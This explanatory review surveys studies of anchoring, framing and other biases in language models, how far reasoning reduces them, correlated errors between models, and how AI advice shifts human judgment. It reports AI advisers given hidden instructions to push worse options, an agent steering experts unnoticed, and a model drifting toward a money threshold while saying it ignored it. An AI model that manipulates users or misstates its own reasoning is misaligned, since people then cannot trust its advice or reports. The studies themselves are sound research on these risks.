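Reasoning clearly reduces some biases when a task has a correct answer that the model can work out. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and a wide range of language models on a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three show it 50 percent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three of them unavailable in any round, and then names the button that favours red. The 46 people who completed the study played 100 games each and were right about 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. GPT-5 mini, the best model, did about as well as the people.

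The game lets researchers measure how well players collect evidence separately from how well they interpret it. The researchers worked out the best possible final answer from the presses each player had made. The difference between that answer's success rate and the player's own is the loss from poor interpretation. The difference between that answer's success rate and a near-optimal player's is the loss from pressing the wrong buttons. Longer reasoning greatly reduced the loss from poor interpretation but only modestly improved the choice of buttons. The best quarter of human players still chose buttons much better than any model.

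To find out what had changed, Guiomar and colleagues fitted a simple model of memory to each player's choices. It keeps a running total of the evidence for each button, measured in log odds:

new total = (1 − β) × old total + evidence from the latest press

With β = 0, the player remembers everything equally well. A positive β means that old evidence fades, and a negative β means that early evidence counts for too much. Suppose a button shows red three times and then green. Each red multiplies the odds that this button, rather than one nobody has pressed, is the special one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The correct odds are 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17 to 1. A player with β = −0.2 would put them at 2.6 to 1, and one with β = 0.2 at 0.63 to 1.

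Another fitted number, κ, measures how closely the player's choices follow these totals. When κ is near zero, the choices are random, and when it is high, the player nearly always picks the button with the most evidence. The last two parameters measure how much the player prefers particular buttons regardless of evidence and how well it avoids unavailable ones. In most of the reasoning models, more reasoning effort moved β towards zero, raised κ for the final answer and weakened the preference for particular buttons. In one example game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's fitted memory still favoured C, but with more reasoning it switched to A.

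In this game, the lasting first impressions that the finite-memory models predict fade with more computation. The tested models also became more like people, but skilled people play this game well, so becoming more accurate also meant becoming more like them. The game contains no irrelevant numbers, so it can't show whether reasoning would remove their influence.

Reasoning can also help a model recognise that two descriptions are equivalent, as the theory of framing predicts when the equivalence is hard to see. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of equivalent problems about what is in front of or behind what. Compared with no reasoning, low reasoning effort raised its accuracy by 20.6 percentage points and its consistency across the two versions by 16.8. On the longest problems, the model answered only 67 percent of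 the pairs consistently, even at high effort.

### Newer models and warnings

Some of the newest models barely respond to irrelevant anchors, but mostly on questions they can already answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models 50 factual questions with anchors 1.5 times too high or too low, each described as the output of a random number generator. On Jhang's scale, 0 means the anchor has no influence and 1 means estimates move as much as the anchors do. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, scored 0.95, so its estimates after a high anchor were typically more than twice those after a low one. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, so its estimates after high and low anchors typically differed by about 3 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low.

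The models also differ in size and knowledge, so this apparent success may not be due to reasoning alone. In a preliminary round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew too many of the answers for a fair test. Knowledge also matters within a single model. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that anchoring in gpt-oss-120b was exactly zero for real facts and almost total for invented quantities. An agent that knows nothing else about a quantity may be right to use the only number it has. Lieder's model also implies that extra steps achieve little when knowledge is vague.

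Older comparisons give mixed results on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found clear anchoring on 22 and 25 percent of questions in two reasoning models, compared with up to 61 percent in very small models. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, showed it on 27 percent, so size could explain most of the difference. Jhang's review cites two more studies. Takenami and colleagues, in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), simulated price negotiations and saw less anchoring in reasoning models. Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor eliminated anchoring in the stronger GPT models.

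Reasoning models have no obvious advantage in resisting framing effects. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions, with each chance described in two ways, such as a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of not succeeding. The wording changed the models' advice in 32.4 percent of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". The rate was 33.4 percent for GPT-5, a reasoning model, and 29.2 percent for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In a follow-up with three of the models, rewriting the probabilities in one standard form reduced the rate from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. As with the investment ratings, the arithmetic is trivial, so the models evidently could have matched the two descriptions but didn't.

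Telling a model which bias to resist may reduce some biases but not others. Everything-PR's *AI Bias Warnings* (2026) describes *Cognitive Mirrors*, an October 2026 study in which the computer scientist Zaynab Shahid asked models each question twice, once plainly and once after a short warning that named the bias, defined it and told the model to resist it. The analysis covers Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B. Estimates after a high anchor were 1.9 times those after a low anchor without the warning, and 1.6 times with it. Describing a choice as a gain raised the share of "yes" answers by 53 percentage points without the warning and by 54 with it.

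The framing result is a clear failure, but the anchoring result is less clear. The fall from 1.9 to 1.6 removes about a quarter of the effect on a logarithmic scale, and ten scenarios are too few to distinguish that from chance. Shahid also limited replies to 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. A fourth model, Qwen 3.6 27B, hit this limit so often that Shahid left it out.

### Why extra reasoning may not act like extra steps

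In the early-stopping model, the anchor is only a starting point, and once the agent has moved away nothing pulls it back. A language model, by contrast, can attend to the anchor again every time it produces a token. Suppose each step still removes a fifth of the distance to a target, but the visible anchor shifts that target by a fraction λ of the way from the right answer to the anchor. The remaining bias after t steps is then

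distance from the anchor to the right answer × [λ + (1 − λ) × 0.8ᵗ]

With λ = 0.15, the bias is 22 percent of the distance after 11 steps and still 15 percent after 28. Further steps reduce it by almost nothing, so a graph of bias against thinking time would look flat.

Other experiments confirm that irrelevant material in a prompt can keep influencing a model during long reasoning. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that, with misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on all four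 of its benchmarks. This may be partly because models write more when they are already confused.

Telling a model to disregard information doesn't remove it from the prompt either. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how far GPT-4.1's yes-or-no decisions about people shifted when the prompt mentioned race and gender. Asking the model what it would have decided without knowing these details more than doubled the shift from the answers it gave when the details were left out. The reliable remedy was to ask a fresh copy of the model without giving it those details.

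Each new word a language model writes also depends on the text before it, including its first guess. In the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, by contrast, each move depends only on the current value, so the starting point's influence fades. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models solved mathematics problems. Between 17 and 48 percent of the tokens came after the model had first reached an answer. Over 90 percent of the checks in this later text left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2 percent corrected a mistake. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning strengthened three small models' preference for options in a particular position and reversed the direction of that preference in a fourth.

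Even when a model revises its estimate repeatedly, it may not get closer to the truth. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. In one case, where the estimate had to be below 40 million to send the money, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the threshold. In most models, longer reasoning was correlated with less bias. But models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate fell on the side that wouldn't send the money, so the correlation doesn't show that reasoning reduced the bias.

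Finally, developers train reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. That training rewards adding up evidence correctly and following a chain of logic, the skills that improved in the button game and the logic problems. Many management decisions have no correct answer to check against. An anchored answer also looks ordinary by itself, and the bias shows only when the same question is asked with a different anchor and the answers are compared. Training that scores one answer at a time therefore does little to teach a model to discount anchors.

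### Three explanations for persistent anchoring

The theory may be wrong, and early stopping may not cause anchoring. Kraishan's results are only weak evidence for this, because the theory applies to an agent that starts from the anchor and spends its time adjusting, and nobody has shown that these models do that. The bus experiment still supports the theory for people. But if its defenders answer every result where longer reasoning leaves anchoring unchanged by saying that the reasoning tokens weren't adjustment steps, the theory predicts nothing about language models until someone identifies those steps independently.

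The model may instead use the extra computation for something other than correcting the bias. This explanation has the best support, since reasoning improves performance on tasks where the model uses it to work out the answer, while in other cases much of it confirms an answer the model already has. It also explains why thinking longer did so little to reduce framing effects, where the necessary calculation is trivial.

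Alternatively, the models may have learned anchoring from people. An imitated bias would persist however long the model reasoned, as anchoring did. But if models generally copied human biases, they should also have shown human-like framing and sunk-cost effects in Kraishan's scenarios, and those effects tended in the opposite direction. It is more plausible that models reproduce the human pattern where their training text makes it familiar. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the model Jev gave the certain option in the original framing problem a probability of about 90 percent with gain wording and 16 to 25 percent with loss wording. In an edited version of the problem, loss wording made the gamble about 11 points less probable, the reverse of the human pattern.

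In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the anchor's influence inside small Qwen and Llama models. High and low anchors acted through much the same pathways within one model, but the pathways carried over less reliably between its pretrained and post-trained versions. Post-training therefore seems to change how an anchor acts, but this doesn't show where the anchor's influence came from.

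### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would control what the model does with its steps. Researchers could ask about quantities the model can estimate only roughly, describe the anchor as random, and make the model compare two candidate values at every step, starting from the anchor. They would require an answer after a random number of steps, so that the stopping point didn't depend on the model's current estimate. If ordinary reasoning fails to remove the bias because its steps aren't spent adjusting the estimate, the anchor's pull should now shrink by a roughly constant factor with each step, for example from 40 to 32 to 26 percent of the distance to the anchor. If the pull doesn't shrink, the anchor must have changed which values the model treats as plausible, and early stopping can't be the main cause.

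To test whether anchoring comes from imitation, researchers need to control the training text. They could train two small networks from scratch, one on each of two sets of invented records of people estimating quantities. In one set, random anchors would pull the estimates halfway towards them, and in the other they would have no effect. Both networks would then practise improving an estimate in steps, starting from a given number. If anchoring comes from imitation, only the first network should show it, and about equally strongly however many steps it takes. If anchoring comes from stopping early, both networks should show it when they have few steps, and neither should when they have many.

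## How far should AI judgment be trusted?

Longer reasoning removes some biases and leaves others, so users need other grounds for deciding how far to trust a model's judgment. A biased adviser may still be the best one available. Trust should depend on how accurate the judgment is compared with the alternative, whether its checkers make the same errors, and whether users notice the errors that remain. If a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its users catch 95 percent of the mistakes, 0.5 percent of cases end in an uncorrected error. A model that is wrong in only 2 percent of cases leaves four times as many uncorrected errors if its users catch none.

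### Accuracy compared with people

In some tasks, AI systems are already far more accurate than the people they would assist. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announces results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians got 36 percent right with textbooks and internet search, and 22 percent without. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

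The physicians were generalists, and hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, so 36 percent probably understates the accuracy hospitals achieve without the system. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Still, a specialist would have to be more than twice as accurate as these generalists to match the system. If the generalists had reviewed the system's diagnoses and substituted their own whenever the two differed, accuracy would have fallen to 36 percent.

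High average accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 86 percent. Small differences in accuracy also became large ones on this stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter test (63.0 percent compared with 92.4).

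If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time. The leading models did better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong in all six attempts, and half from prompts it got wrong only sometimes. A user can discover the occasional mistakes by asking again, but not the constant ones, because the model repeats the same wrong answer.

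People aren't perfectly reliable on these tasks either. Working with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, individual raters got 90.8 percent of the original prompts right, even though the researchers had dropped every prompt that fewer than three of four raters solved. Someone with that accuracy on each of four versions would get all four right 68 percent of the time if their mistakes were independent. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose prompts that had made at least one model fail, and 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception rather than judgment. But it would be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model and not from the person it might replace.

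### Errors that judges share

Someone who doubts one judgment can collect several and take the average. Suppose there are n judges, each judge's errors have variance s², and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of the summed errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², because every judge contributes s² and every ordered pair of judges contributes rs². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

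With ten independent judges, r is 0 and the variance falls to 0.1s². If r is 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.64s², about the same as with 1.6 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would lower it only slightly further, to 0.604s².

Adding more judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If the same anchor biases ten copies of a model, their answers will agree closely, which can make the wrong answer look well supported.

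Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If each had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

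*Great Models Think Alike* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It too found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so a judge may approve a wrong answer partly because it would have made the same mistake.

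Suppose a user accepts an answer whenever two models agree on it, and each model is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent and there are three wrong options, both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases and will agree on the same wrong answer in about 0.3 percent. If the second model is instead also wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those, the user will accept a wrong answer in 3 percent of cases. The check still removes most of the errors, but it leaves nine times as many as it would if the models' errors were independent.

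Those studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In Kelly and colleagues' families where at least three models failed, the hardest of the four prompts accounted for 61 percent of the failures on average, compared with 43 percent if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined. Consulting several models on that version would have given little protection.

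Human and model errors overlapped less. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for the models. Across 19 kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A person is therefore a useful check on a model's reading of a picture, but a much weaker one on a bias that people have too. If a manager and a model have both read last year's sales target, it may pull both forecasts the same way, and the manager will find the model's forecast reasonable. The more general a bias is, the less likely a second opinion is to expose it, unless the second judge hasn't seen whatever caused it.

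People also tend to forget that two opinions can rest on the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that radiologists treated an AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10 percent, and a shadow on a scan multiplies its odds by four. The probability should rise to 31 percent. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the shadow and the radiologist counts it twice, the radiologist's estimate will rise to 64 percent.

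The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. More generally, Collins notes in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that people typically do better with AI advice than without it, but still worse than the AI alone. Moving towards an accurate adviser's answer isn't a bias in itself, and many people move too little.

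### Do users notice when AI influences them?

In other settings people follow AI much more closely. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who use an AI agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each specialist worked with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to analyse whether a fictional farm cooperative should expand or end an advice service for its members.

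The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each. For example, analysts could measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. For each decision, the agent made the best honest case for one option, chosen by coin toss. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. That result is consistent with the agent settling 72 percent of the decisions and the analysts making the other 28 percent independently, agreeing with it half the time. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 60 percent of those who already had a view changed it when the agent disagreed.

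These choices affected the final advice. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, and each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. The agent's four random preferences were enough to predict whether it recommended expanding or ending the service 82 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent also had a random preference about the recommendation itself, but the effect of that preference was small enough to be due to chance.

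Yet the agent also seems to have prevented many mistakes. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison is weaker than the one about preferences, because the coin toss didn't decide who worked with AI. 新智元 reports that 11 analysts chose to work without it, and they may have differed in skill from the rest. The percentages therefore correspond to 6 flawed analyses out of 11 and 3 out of 50. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

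The results suggest that an agent can improve the parts of a task that have a right answer while its own preferences decide the rest. This may do no harm for a single analyst, since both options were defensible, but it becomes a problem when many analysts use the same model. Suppose ten teams face one of these decisions. If they choose independently and at random, at least nine will pick the same option about 2 percent of the time. If they all use an agent with the same preference and follow it 86 percent of the time, at least nine will agree about 58 percent of the time. An outsider who didn't know about the agent would mistake this agreement for strong independent support.

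The analysts would probably not have warned that outsider. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People overlooked such influences on their judgment before AI, too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses. Experienced estate agents followed the false prices as closely as students did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

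Expertise may help more when there is a mistake to find. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the work into parts and examined what the agent had done, so they finished less. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, both options were sound, so scrutiny would have found no error, and education and experience didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence.

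Users' satisfaction is also weak evidence that an AI adviser can be trusted. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. In financial decisions, 86.8 percent of participants called such an adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral one. If half of all advisers had the hidden instruction, learning that a user found one helpful would lower the probability that it had the instruction only from 50 to 47 percent.

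### Losing the option of "I don't know"

AI advice can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult an AI. The researchers deliberately chose questions that this AI nearly always got wrong.

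The third version of the experiment had 843 participants. Half of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

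Access to the AI replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers and also lowered the share of correct answers, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or could have guessed. When no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with access to the AI, in the experiment that measured it.

Payment made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately, but it narrowed the gap only slightly. With these shares, the average participant lost 0.5 cents per question without AI and 6 cents with it. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

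Because the AI was almost always wrong, these experiments show how readily people defer, but not whether deferring is a bad policy. Under the same payments, someone who copied an AI that was right more than 47.5 percent of the time would earn more on average than participants without one. The danger is that people may defer as readily to an unreliable model as to a reliable one. Nobody has yet tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI's advice is usually right.

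### What the user's messages do to the model

Users also influence models. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for nine biases. Each model faced the same decisions with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that showed one of the nine biases.

With no earlier message, the models' average bias scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. Adding a neutral message raised the score of seven of the eight models by 0.02 to 0.09. A biased message raised it less than a neutral one in most models, perhaps because models respond more carefully when the bias is obvious. Compared with no message, a biased message raised six models' scores by 0.02 to 0.05, left GPT-4o's unchanged, and lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's by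 0.06.

Users didn't pass their specific biases on to the models. A message that showed loss aversion, for instance, produced no more loss aversion than a message that showed another bias. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was the only bias that grew in all eight models, and it grew whichever bias the user had shown. The messages' content hardly affected anchoring.

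The scores are unsigned, so the rise may only mean that an extra message made the answers less stable. Even so, the effect of neutral messages is a reason to be cautious about most research on biases in language models. That research uses a fresh chat for each question, and a model may behave differently in the middle of a conversation.

### Which checks help?

Reversing a question is easy and has good evidence behind it. A user can ask once about the clients a firm kept and once about the clients it lost, or list the options in both orders. The difference between the two answers shows how much the wording or order matters, and averaging them removes the effect if the two versions shift the answer by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the CFA Institute's tests, giving a model both descriptions worked better than explaining the bias to it. Zhang and colleagues got much steadier advice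 by rewriting every probability in one standard form. But reversal exposes only the errors that depend on what the user reverses, so it would not reveal that a model overrates every firm by 2 points.

Hiding an irrelevant number works because a model can't be influenced by an anchor it never sees. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, a fresh copy of the model without the irrelevant details did better than a copy that tried to disregard them. But it can be hard to know what to hide. A house's listing price may be unrealistically high, or it may reflect a new roof that the description leaves out. For a number like this, a user can get one estimate without it and another with it, then decide whether the difference is justified.

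There is less direct evidence for asking the model before giving one's own view. In Weerasekara and colleagues' tests, the content of a user's message mattered less than the presence of any message. But those tests didn't cover the most worrying case, in which the user's view is a number that can act as an anchor. Asking first also keeps the two opinions more independent. If a person and a model have equally variable errors, averaging their estimates halves the variance when the errors are independent. If showing the model the person's estimate raises the correlation between their errors to 0.6, averaging reduces the variance by only a fifth.

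People can likewise write down an answer before they look at the model's. According to IT之家, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents ask for the user's position first, or present the strongest arguments on both sides. Most analysts who already had a view abandoned it when the agent disagreed, so having one in advance isn't enough. With a written record, a reviewer could at least see that they had changed their minds and ask why.

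Adding models is worthwhile mainly when they make different mistakes. By the formula for averages, the mean of two judgments whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.6s², slightly less than the 0.64s² for ten judgments with a correlation of 0.6. Kim and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee a low correlation. Users can estimate the correlation by testing the models on past cases with known outcomes and counting how often they make the same error. A person may be the best second judge when a model has a weakness that people don't share, such as counting objects in pictures.

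Finally, an organisation that relies on a model can audit it for each bias that matters to its decisions, and should test for errors in both directions. In Kraishan's scenarios, the models showed the reverse of the human framing effect, so a user who corrected for the human bias would have increased the error. An audit of anchoring needs high anchors, low anchors and no anchor, with a signed score for each. It also needs many scenarios. If scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of five has a standard error of 0.13, which could hide a bias as large as the anchoring Kraishan measured. With 100 scenarios, the standard error falls to 0.03.

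The scenarios should be new ones from the organisation's own work, because models may have learned the answers to famous problems. In 8 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the actual prompt. An auditor also has to repeat the tests when the model changes. On the exam's strictest consistency measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 percent and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7 percent.
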